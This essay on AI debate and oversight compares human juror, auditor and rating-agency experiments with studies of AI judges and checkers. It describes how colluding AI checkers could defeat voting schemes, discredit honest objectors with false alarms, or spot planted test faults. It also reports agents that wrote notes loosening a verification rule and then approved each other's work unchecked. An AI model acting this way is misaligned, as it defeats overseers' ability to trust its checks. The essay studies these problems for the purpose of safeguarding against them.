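In debate, the developer gives the two systems opposed rewards. Yudkowsky argues that this doesn't determine what the systems will want. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. Similarly, a debater trained to win might come to want something that helped it win in training, such as computing power, and two such debaters could agree to share it.

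Christiano replies by pointing to the usual training method, gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that would have improved a model's score on the examples it has just seen. If an agent in the cookie game lets a theft happen, the method compares its score with what it would have scored by interfering, assuming the other agent behaved the same way. Interfering would have scored 1 more, so training pushes the agent towards interfering. The agent gets no credit for any favour the other might do in return for allowing the theft.

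For simple enough problems, Christiano can guarantee that, over many rounds, the trained model scores nearly as well as any fixed alternative would have in the same situations. A model that kept tolerating theft would score worse than one that always interfered. The guarantee requires that small improvements lead reliably to the best model, which is not generally true of large neural networks.

Cao and Hu's retraining leads to collusion because it compares average profits after high-price advice with average profits after low-price advice, without holding the other seller's price fixed. If it did, the low price would earn 0.4 more in every round. The same shared model could therefore learn to compete or to collude, depending on how the provider calculates which advice worked.

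Christiano limits his argument to systems whose only goal is to do the immediate task well. He broadly agrees that anyone who combines several agents with conflicting long-term goals should expect a compromise between those goals. He also admits that training could produce a system that makes plans and is inclined to collude, though in 2015 he saw little reason to expect it. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mainly about whether training will produce systems with lasting goals. High scores in training cannot settle this, because a debater that planned to collude later could score just as well as an honest one.

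Exactly opposed goals would solve the problem. If one system wanted as many staples as possible and the other as few as possible, no division of the universe would please both. Christiano thinks even nearly opposed goals would help, since they leave the systems fewer deals to make. But the developer would have to give each system a precise and lasting goal, and according to Yudkowsky nobody knows how to do that. A developer who did know how could make the systems honest instead.

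### How many systems have to collude

Suppose each of five checkers would join a plot with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If any one of them can stop a dangerous plan, the plot succeeds 59 per cent of the time. If the developer follows the majority vote, the plot succeeds 99 per cent of the time, because three colluders are enough. With twenty checkers and a rule that one alarm stops the plan, the plot's chance of success falls to 12 per cent. But if all twenty are copies that make the same choice, it stays at 90 per cent. Silence from all twenty does not prove collusion, because they may have made the same honest mistake.

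The developer must also receive the alarm. If a single AI system summarises the twenty reports for him, the plotters need only that system's help. The same is true if one system chooses which checkers to consult or keeps the record of their findings. These positions need more protection than the others, and adding checkers elsewhere does not make them more secure.

Stopping work whenever one checker objects also stops sound plans. If each of twenty honest checkers objects to 5 per cent of sound plans, and their mistakes are independent, 64 per cent of sound plans will draw at least one objection. A developer under pressure to finish the work will soon start overruling lone objectors.

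He may even have good statistical grounds for doing so. Suppose one plan in a hundred is sabotaged, and nineteen checkers stay silent about each sabotaged plan while the only honest one objects. The developer also sees exactly one objection to about 38 per cent of sound plans, so a lone objection raises the probability of sabotage from 1 per cent to only 2.6 per cent. The colluding checkers could lower that probability by raising false alarms about sound plans.

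An honest system can overcome this if it has evidence the developer can test, such as an input that makes a program leak its users' passwords. If it can offer only its opinion that a plan is dangerous, the others can accuse it of lying, and the developer is as poorly placed to judge as a patient whose surgeon says a colleague's operation was unnecessary. The developer could plant faults to test the checkers and give more weight to those that report them. But a checker capable enough to recognise the tests could report every planted fault and stay silent about the real ones.

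## Whether a judge who knows less can tell which side is right

A single honest checker is of little use to a developer who cannot tell which checker is honest. In the standard model of cheap talk, a judge who hears two opposed experts and does not know which to trust should ignore both. Two political scientists tested this prediction in an experiment with students, using school mathematics problems and small payments.

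### Jurors who do not know which expert to trust

In *Nothing But the Truth*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) gave 324 students problems from the SAT, the American college admissions test. Each student had 60 seconds to choose between two answers. A right answer earned 50 cents, a wrong one cost 50 cents, and a blank cost nothing. A control group worked alone.

In the other groups, the experimenters picked two students for each problem to act as experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert gained 50 cents for every juror who got the problem right and lost 50 cents for every juror who got it wrong. The other expert's pay was the reverse. With the usual eleven jurors, each expert could win or lose up to $5.50. Both experts could lie. The jurors knew that the experts were opponents, but not which one was on their side.

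Usually the friendly expert told the truth and the hostile one lied, so the jurors heard one expert support each answer. Jurors who heard the experts were about 14 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than students working alone, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Nearly all of the gain came from problems on which both experts gave the right answer, where jurors' chance of success rose by 37 points. The jurors seem to have assumed that experts who agreed were telling the truth, which was a good rule because both experts lied on only two occasions. When the experts contradicted each other, the jurors did no better than students working alone.

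Boudreau and McCubbins then changed the rules. In some versions the experts paid a fine for every lie. In others the experimenters silently corrected false statements before the jurors heard them, either every time or depending on the roll of a die. In another version the experts gave reasons for their answers and replied to each other, with up to three turns each. The table compares the experts' honesty with that of experts under the basic rules, and the jurors' accuracy with that of the control group.

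| Rule added to the contest | Change in experts' truth-telling (points) | Change in jurors' accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | +14 (not significant) |
| $15 fine for a lie | +44 | +56 |
| $5 fine for a lie | +45 | +50 |
| $1 fine for a lie | +41 | +51 |
| Every lie corrected | +22 (not significant) | +54 |
| Every lie corrected, with a $1 fine | +46 | +58 |
| Half chance of correction | +5 (not significant) | +23 |
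| Half chance of correction, with a $1 fine if caught | +41 | +46 |
| Experts exchange reasons | −11 (not significant) | +44 |

The smallest fine, $1, made experts almost as honest as one fifteen times larger. This was surprising because the hostile expert gained a dollar whenever a juror switched from the right answer to the wrong one, so a lie that fooled two jurors would have more than covered the fine. Correcting lies without a fine hardly changed the experts' behaviour, although the jurors still benefited from the corrections.

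The experimenters could fine every lie because they knew the correct answers. A court does not know the answers, which is why it needs the experts. It can punish a witness for perjury only if it can show that she knew her statement was false, which is difficult when the statement is a professional opinion.

The exchange of reasons requires no such knowledge, so its result is the most relevant to a real court. The friendly expert always told the truth and the hostile one always lied, so the jurors always heard contradictory answers, and the exchange made neither expert more honest. The jurors still did much better than students working alone, presumably because some could recognise a bad reason for an answer they could not have worked out themselves.

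### Which jurors the experts helped

Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, used the same experiments to ask whether weaker jurors benefited as much as stronger ones. They split the students by their scores on the mathematics part of the SAT. They also called a problem hard if fewer than half of the control group solved it. The table shows estimated earnings per problem. Guessing would earn nothing on average, and a perfect juror would earn 50 cents. (One estimate is above 50 because it comes from a statistical model.)

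| Cents earned per problem | Weaker students | Stronger students | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Experts give answers only | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| $15 fine for a lie | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| $1 fine for a lie | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Experts exchange reasons for free | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Experts pay $1 each time they give a reason | 24 | 35 | 41 | 12 |

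Without fines or reasons, the contest helped only the stronger students, and only slightly. They could sometimes solve the problem themselves and so tell which expert was lying. A large fine removed the difference between stronger and weaker students, because a juror who knows that the fine deters both experts from lying does not need to understand the problem.

Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that exchanging reasons also closes the gap between weaker and stronger students. The evidence for this is thin. When experts had to pay to give reasons, the gap was 11 cents, barely below the 12 cents in the basic contest. The 11-cent gap just misses statistical significance, while the 12-cent gap just reaches it. The weaker students were also not especially weak, since some had scored higher than 86 per cent of test-takers nationwide.

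Hearing the experts' reasons, rather than only their answers, raised jurors' earnings from 25 cents to 45 on easy problems but did not raise them on hard ones. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the arguments about hard problems were too difficult to follow or turned into accusations of lying. Rebuttal therefore helped most with problems that most jurors could have solved without experts.

Small differences in these tables are weak evidence. With a 50 per cent chance of correction, for example, jurors lost 9 cents per hard problem when there was no fine, earned 43 cents when the fine was $1, and earned 14 cents when it was $2. There is no obvious reason why doubling the fine would make jurors so much worse off. Participants also behave oddly for reasons unrelated to trust. In an earlier experiment by Boudreau, students answered only 83 per cent of the problems correctly even though the experimenters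 guaranteed that a single expert's statement was true.

### Experts who believe their own side

The hostile student knew she was lying, but a hired expert may sincerely come to see a case as her client does. That would explain why the forensic experts in Murrie and colleagues' 2013 experiment favoured whichever side had hired them. The experiment assigned them to sides at random, so their bias cannot be due to lawyers picking experts who already agreed with them. In a real trial lawyers do pick their experts, so the experts a jury hears may disagree even more.

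A fine for lying does nothing to correct this bias, because the expert believes what she says. The jurors' rule of trusting experts who agree should still work. If two experts reach the same conclusion despite being biased towards opposite sides, the evidence is probably strong. When they disagree, jurors may want to average their opinions. Suppose an offender deserves a score of 24 on a 40-point scale of dangerousness, and each expert leans 4 points towards her own side. The jury hears 28 and 20, and the average is right. But if the prosecution consulted several experts and called the one who said 33, the average becomes 26.5, and the jury has no way of knowing that the prosecution chose its expert this way.

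A court can appoint its own expert, who works for neither side. Jurors then don't have to decide which of two partisan experts to believe, but they adopt the court expert's mistakes. The appointment improves their decisions only if she is wrong less often than they would have been after hearing both sides. Judging by the students' earnings, this is most likely on hard questions, where jurors who hear competing experts do little better than guessing.

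Courts can also question opposing experts together. Lawyers call this concurrent evidence or, informally, hot-tubbing, and it became common in Australia. The experts usually meet beforehand and write down where they agree and disagree. In court they sit side by side, where the judge questions them and they can question each other. An expert may exaggerate less when another expert is sitting next to her and can answer at once.

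Among Boudreau and McCubbins's experiments, the one in which experts exchanged reasons is closest to questioning experts together. It suggests that this method will help with disputes a layperson can nearly follow but do little for the hardest ones. However, their jurors could only read a transcript, while a judge in court can ask what a term means or why a step follows. Their hostile expert also had no reputation to lose. A real hearing might therefore work better, particularly if the experts have already set aside the points they agree on.

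### From jurors to AI judges

Early experiments on AI debate gave the debaters information the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Debate helped both people and weaker AI models find the right answer, and it helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer, right or wrong, with no opponent.

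*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank, and judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question alone. Later experiments have tried to find out when debate helps a judge who has all the material but is less able than the debaters.

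*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 set. A stronger model wrote a solution and argued for it. The same model, in the role of critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the stronger model still defended its solution, but there was no critic.

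The paper scores each judge by averaging how well it identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything gets a low score. The table shows how much debate improved this score (out of 100) over consultancy, and the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge did its own checking, without critic | Judge did its own checking, with critic |
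|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones when each worked alone. In the other two, it was no better or barely better. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone was not enough to produce a gain.

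The two judges that gained nothing also checked less once they had a critic's argument to read. They tended to summarise the argument, while the successful judges tested it. For example, if the critic said a program failed on a certain input, a successful judge would trace what the program did with that input.

These two explanations are hard to separate with only five pairings, because both conditions held in three and both failed in the other two. The judges that improved scored within 3 points of the critic, roughly what they would have scored by copying its verdict. These critics had no reason to mislead the judge, and checking may matter more when a critic does.

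Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right ones about as often as before. This helps developers who train models on the verdicts, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat the mistake. But the size of the gain depends on details such as the judge's instructions. When these were simpler, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14 points to 7.3.

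Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Without the later rounds of rebuttal, the judges in the successful pairings reached the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. This does not necessarily contradict Krishna and Morgan's case for rebuttal, because their second engineer wants to distort the budget, while the critic here was free to agree with the solution and gained nothing by attacking it. A developer with critics like these can save money by asking for only one critique, but the result does not show that one is enough when critics are trying to win.

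### Letting the experts settle it

If the critic's honest opinion is mainly what helps the judge, the experts may not need to be opponents. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* compared its cooperative procedure with debate. Over up to five turns, each of two models looks for the crux, the premise or step on which they differ, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. In the debate version, neither model can change its answer.

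The paper used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, many at graduate level. On each question, two capable models had disagreed and one of them was right. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| How the judge reached its answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Without help | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
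| After reading two separate arguments | 57.0% |
| After the models tried to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |

The judges did far better with debate than alone, but much of the improvement came from narrowing the choice to two answers. Since one of the two was always right, a judge could have scored 50 per cent by guessing. The weak judges also did better in eight of the twelve test settings when each model wrote its own case without reading the other's, so they seem to have learned little from the models' replies to each other.

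Cooperation beat debate in ten of the twelve settings, largely because the models effectively made the decision instead of the judge. They reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases, and the judge whose decisions the paper reports accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. A judge who knew which model in each pair was usually more accurate, and always sided with it, would have been right 64.6 per cent of the time, which is slightly better on average than relying on the discussion. The discussion did better than this rule with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, and worse with GPT-4o and Claude.

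The advantage of cooperation also disappeared with better judges. The GPT-4o and Claude pair was tested with three judges. Cooperation was 6.3 points better than debate for the judge that did worst at answering the questions alone, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the other two. An able judge can learn from watching two experts attack each other's reasoning, so it loses more than a weak judge does when the experts present an agreed answer instead.

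The paper assumes that the models broadly follow their instructions and reason in good faith. It also warns of "agreement traps," in which both models settle on the wrong answer. If they colluded, a judge who accepts almost every agreed answer would have no protection. The result is therefore encouraging for a developer whose models make honest mistakes, but offers little reassurance to one who suspects them of deception.

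### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Judges may also have an opinion before a debate begins. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. In each test the judge picked one of two statements about one subject, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief, for example, that supersonic airliners had never existed.

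Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In a separate group that questioned a single AI consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, while those judges became more confident. A total of 507 people took part across all versions of the experiment.

The improvement is real but smaller than it looks. If the judges in the debate group had forgotten their first answers and tossed coins, their accuracy would still have risen from 41.3 to about 50 per cent. Roughly half of the gain could therefore come from judges losing confidence in a wrong belief, without any skill at recognising the better argument. Judgements made with high confidence were more often correct. Across the debate and group experiments, judges were right in 61 per cent of all judgements made after a debate, and in 74 per cent of those where they reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100.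 A developer could act on the confident verdicts and check the others further.

Combining several judges' verdicts worked better still. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

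AI judges gave mixed results. The table shows their accuracy when Carro and colleagues did not give them any particular belief to start with.

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

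Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline are statistically significant. Gemma, a small model, answered most questions correctly before reading the arguments but was slightly less accurate than a coin toss afterward.

Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold true or false beliefs, to imitate the human groups. Debate helped some of these judges, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent overall, and from 4 to 20 per cent among the copies with false beliefs. But it lowered the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet 4 copies with false beliefs from 13 to 8 per cent. A model may stick to a false belief because it was instructed to, so these tests are a poor substitute for tests of judges who are sincerely mistaken. Panels of seven AI judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three, and forcing a panel of copies of the same model to reach a consensus made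 it less accurate.

### Why the results differ

Debate is most useful when it gives the judge facts she did not have. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the debaters had read a text that the judge had not, much as the lawyers for the factory and the neighbour had their water tests. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment probably also learned facts from the debates. Most of the AI judges would already have seen these facts in training, which explains why they were so accurate before any debate. They had little to learn from one, and a persuasive argument for the false statement could still mislead them.

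Once the judge has all the facts, she has to evaluate the arguments, which is much easier if she can test them. A claim that a program fails on a particular input is easier to check than a claim about an unfamiliar chemical reaction. Criticism produced clear gains in the programming and puzzle experiments, whereas weak judges did no better than chance after debates on graduate-level questions. Boudreau and McCubbins found a similar difference between easy and hard mathematics problems. These comparisons are rough, because the experiments also differed in their models and rules.

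Whether a model can choose its position may be an especially important difference in the rules. Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a statement to defend, so a debater's support for a statement was no evidence that it was true, and the judge had to rely entirely on the quality of the arguments. A critic that can choose whether to agree gives the judge its opinion as well as its reasons, as does a model that can abandon its answer after hearing a better one. If these models are honest and more capable than the judge, she can do well by following their opinions without understanding much of what they say. This may explain much of the favourable results for a single critique and for cooperation, and those results would be the first to worsen if the models began to deceive.

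A judge's initial accuracy affects how much any procedure can improve it. Carro and colleagues picked human judges so that about half began with a false belief, which left plenty of room for improvement. An AI judge that is already right nine times in ten has far more room to get worse than to improve. If an experiment reports only accuracy after the debate, readers cannot tell whether the judge learned something or already knew the answer.

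The gap in ability between debaters and judge also matters, but no simple rule fits the evidence. Kenton and colleagues found that debate could reduce accuracy both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when judge and debaters were the same model. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap is moderate, though they did not vary the gap directly. Their AI judges roughly fit this pattern, but their human judges do not, since they presumably faced the largest gap and still gained from debate. Engels and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of oversight in games, including debate, and found that all of them failed more often as the gap grew.

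Part of the confusion comes from measuring general ability. A model may outperform the judge on most benchmarks and still be no better at spotting a faulty program. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends testing, before using debate, whether the critic beats the judge at the task in question and whether the judge checks what the critic says. Developers can run the first test only on problems whose answers they already know. They then have to assume that the critic's advantage and honesty will carry over to problems they cannot solve.

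### Debaters that learn to win

In the 2026 experiments described so far, nobody trained the models to win. The developers of debate intend to do so, which could make a debater better at exposing lies or better at telling them. Carro and colleagues point out that their debaters defended fixed statements, so the experiment shows how judges cope with a typical falsehood. A deceptive system would instead choose the falsehood it could defend best.

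The research on training that Carro and colleagues review gives some support to each side. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) made judges more accurate by training models in debates against copies of themselves. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematical problems with a weaker model as the judge. The debaters became more accurate, but they also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A second paper led by Kenton (2026) found that, compared with standard training on another model's ratings, debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high marks without doing the task properly. Debate can thus improve on a single AI judge even if debaters sometimes fool the judge. A developer who relies on the verdicts would also need to know how often that happens, and cannot learn this from a judge who has been fooled.

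## Whether checkers stay opposed to those they check

Debaters in an experiment oppose each other because the experimenter tells them to. Outside experiments, a checker may be paid by the people she checks, or may find it easier to approve their work than to question it. The models of bribery show what it should cost to keep such a checker honest, but not how often real checkers become dishonest. A field experiment in India measured this for pollution auditors, and several experiments from 2026 looked for similar behaviour in AI agents, AI models that carry out tasks over many steps.

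### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, began requiring highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons of the year and reported to the state regulator. No auditor could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any who filed false reports.

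Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the audits unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. Some auditors presumably saved money by skipping measurements. Because factories could shop around, a reputation for leniency also brought in customers. The three-year limit on keeping the same auditor could do little about this, since a factory could replace one lenient auditor with another.

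Together with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in 2009 and 2010 on 473 small and medium-sized factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old rules and moved the other 233, chosen at random, to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from engineering colleges came back unannounced and remeasured a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
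4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges never audited factories of this kind themselves, so they had no customers among them to please. Late in the second year, they also remeasured pollution at a sample of factories under the old rules, whose auditors did not know this might happen. The table compares the auditors' readings with the colleges' for all pollutants.

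| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Excess in the auditors' reports (points) | 29 | 5 |

The false readings clustered just under the legal limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported 73 per cent of airborne particle readings as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. An auditor who invents a figure has good reason to choose one that is legal but unremarkable. The new rules reduced the auditors' share in that range to 39 per cent, still well above the colleges' 14 per cent.

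Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010. These firms reported more violations at factories under the new system than at factories under the old one, by about as much as in the whole sample. The new system therefore did not work simply by attracting more honest firms.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread around their average.) Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules raise the estimate, which drops to 0.14 if the highest 0.5 per cent of readings are capped.

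The share of readings within the legal limit hardly differed between the two groups in this survey, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. Those factories had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the factories.

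### Which changes made the auditors honest

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the new system contributed, because every factory in the group received all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some rechecking. If a central fund paid auditors well but nobody rechecked their readings, they could still take bribes on top of the fee. Random assignment would not help much if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements.

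Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. When it began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend, while reports under the old rules barely changed. This evidence is weaker than the main result because something else might have changed at the same time. Rechecking may also have worked on its own, since auditors reported more accurately on factories under the old rules when the colleges had recently visited another of their clients. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the firms that received it kept filing false reports for the factories that still chose their own auditors.

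The bonus can be compared with the reward in the models of bribery. An auditor who fell from the top half to the bottom quarter lost 17,500 rupees on every audit. Habitual lying would cost her that much, but a single lie rarely would, because the colleges remeasured only a fifth of her readings and judged her on the average.

In 2015 Gujarat's regulator made random assignment of auditors compulsory, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials. 3ie, which helped pay for the study, attributes the reform partly to unusual local conditions. Courts had long supervised pollution control in Gujarat, and even the factories and auditors agreed that the old system was failing. Clients who are content with lenient auditors may fight to keep choosing them.

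### Ratings that the borrower pays for

Companies that borrow by issuing bonds usually pay an agency to rate how likely they are to repay. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of whether this affects the ratings. One of them, Strobl and Xia (2011), compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake. Different methods could explain why the two agencies disagreed, but not so easily why they disagreed more when more business was at stake.

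Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of securities built from pools of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that handled new business, and the difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Both teams had the same employer, so the result suggests that a checker's closeness to the customer can matter, in addition to who pays her firm. Neither study assigned raters to companies at random, so the Gujarat experiment is better evidence that these arrangements cause false reports.

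American reforms mostly left auditors and rating agencies paid by those they check. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of public companies under a new oversight body. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission had urged Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but the Act did not require it. In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded the rating agencies to demand their fees in advance, so a borrower could no longer refuse to pay for a bad rating. It could still take its next bond to another agency. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of such auditors.

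### AI agents that stop asking for evidence

An AI checker has no fees to lose, but it can still learn to approve work it has not examined. Shi, Zhang and Yang showed this in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). Luo, Fu and colleagues describe their experiment in *PROVE* (2026) and try to train the behaviour away.

Two agents work together for ten rounds. In each round, each agent solves its own task, such as analysing a piece of code, and then approves or rejects the other's answer. It may approve an answer only after receiving the complete log of how the other agent reached it. But each pair can exchange only about 1,000 characters per round, and the logs typically run from 3,000 to 17,000, so an agent that follows the rule must reject every answer. After each round the agents learn whether their verdicts were correct, and each writes a private note that it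 will see in later rounds.

Agents usually obey the rule at first, but in 93.6 per cent of runs across ten models, both agents eventually approved each other's work without the log.

The scoring explains why. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict on the other agent's answer is correct. It earns another 10 if the other agent judges its own answer correctly, but its own verdict cannot affect that in the same round. Suppose the other agent's answer is right with probability p. Without the log, an agent that approves the answer can expect

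10 × p

points for its verdict, and an agent that rejects it can expect

10 × (1 − p).

Approval therefore earns more points on average whenever p is more than one half. The agents that Luo and colleagues studied were right about 87 per cent of the time, so approval earned 8.7 points on average and rejection 1.3. An agent that obeyed the rule was repeatedly told that it had made a mistake. One wrote in its notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing," and then began to approve. Of 100 agents based on the model Qwen3.6, 98 wrote a note loosening the rule before they first broke it.

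The scoring would barely reward careful checking even if checkers could send the log. An agent that read the log and never made a mistake would earn 10 points, only 1.3 more than one that approved everything unread. In a second version of the experiment, agents could send their full logs, but the untrained agents still approved without a complete log in 35 per cent of their verdicts, even when Luo and colleagues ignored small formatting differences.

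A developer might respond by punishing agents for approving bad work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong rejection costs 1, and a wrong approval costs 1 plus an extra penalty λ. Blind approval stops paying only if λ is greater than

(4p − 2) / (1 − p).

The penalty must be at least 11 points at 87 per cent accuracy, 36 at 95 per cent and 196 at 99 per cent. As the agents get better at their work, checking them becomes less worthwhile, so the developer has to punish missed errors more severely. He could instead plant so many faults that most answers were wrong, but then agents would do best by rejecting every answer without reading it.

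### Collusion or a badly designed reward

Shi and colleagues call this behaviour collusion, but each agent earns more by approving, whatever the other one does. In economic models of bribery and price-fixing, each party gives up something because it expects a favour.

Luo and colleagues ran a test that helps separate the two explanations. They paired an untrained agent with one they had trained to insist on the log. The trained agent approved without the log in only 8.5 per cent of its verdicts, so it rarely returned the other's leniency. The untrained agent still approved without the log 69 per cent of the time, about as often as with an untrained partner (72.5 per cent). If it had been trading favours, it should have stopped being lenient. It behaved more as if it had given up on the rule because it was reprimanded every time it applied it.

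Rewards do not fully explain why agents approve unverified work. All ten models faced the same scoring but responded differently. On the ten sets of tasks that Luo and colleagues used for testing, both agents approved without the log in 85 per cent of rounds with Gemini 3.7 Flash, but in only 14 per cent with Gemma 4 31B. Gemma's agents were right slightly more often than Gemini's, so they had at least as much to gain by approving. According to Luo and colleagues, *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that agents kept approving unverified work after the incentive had gone and a new partner had arrived. The habit may therefore remain if a developer corrects the reward late.

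The experiment also gave the agents a rule that made useful checking impossible, because a principal who enforced it would have rejected every answer, good or bad. But the agents had clear instructions to earn points only while following the rule, and they broke it. Many also skipped the log when it was available.

The approvals are nearly useless to the principal under either description. If agents approve almost everything and 87 per cent of the answers are right, he can be about 87 per cent confident in an answer without asking them. The distinction matters more when he chooses a remedy. Changing the agents' partners or hiding their identities can break up an exchange of favours, but it would not stop agents that each do better by approving. Shi and colleagues found that giving the agents less memory of earlier rounds reduced the problem. But losing that memory also makes an agent much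 less useful on a long project.

### Training agents to insist on evidence

Luo and colleagues kept the agents' memory and the misleading feedback, and changed only what training rewards.

| Reward in training | Approve | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, answer right | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, answer wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Rejecting without the log now earns a higher reward than approving without it, however reliable the other agent is. With the log, a correct verdict earns more than a refusal to judge. Luo and colleagues also rewarded the agents for solving their own tasks, because a version trained without this reward got worse at them. They trained Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, on 192 runs of six rounds each, then tested it on ten rounds with new tasks.

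| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which both agents approved without the log* | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that approved without the log* | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 25.0% | 70.4% |
| Own tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |

\* When the agents could not send the full log. The other rows also include the version in which they could.

The trained agents rejected more answers than the untrained ones, so they were told more than three times as often that they had wrongly rejected one. They still followed the rule, including when Luo and colleagues reworded it or changed the length of the messages.

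Training taught the agents to wait for the log more than to find faults in it. Most of the improvement in rejecting wrong answers came from cases where the log could not arrive, in which the agents rejected nearly everything. When the log could arrive, the published figures imply that the trained agents still approved about half of the wrong answers, compared with about 70 per cent before training.

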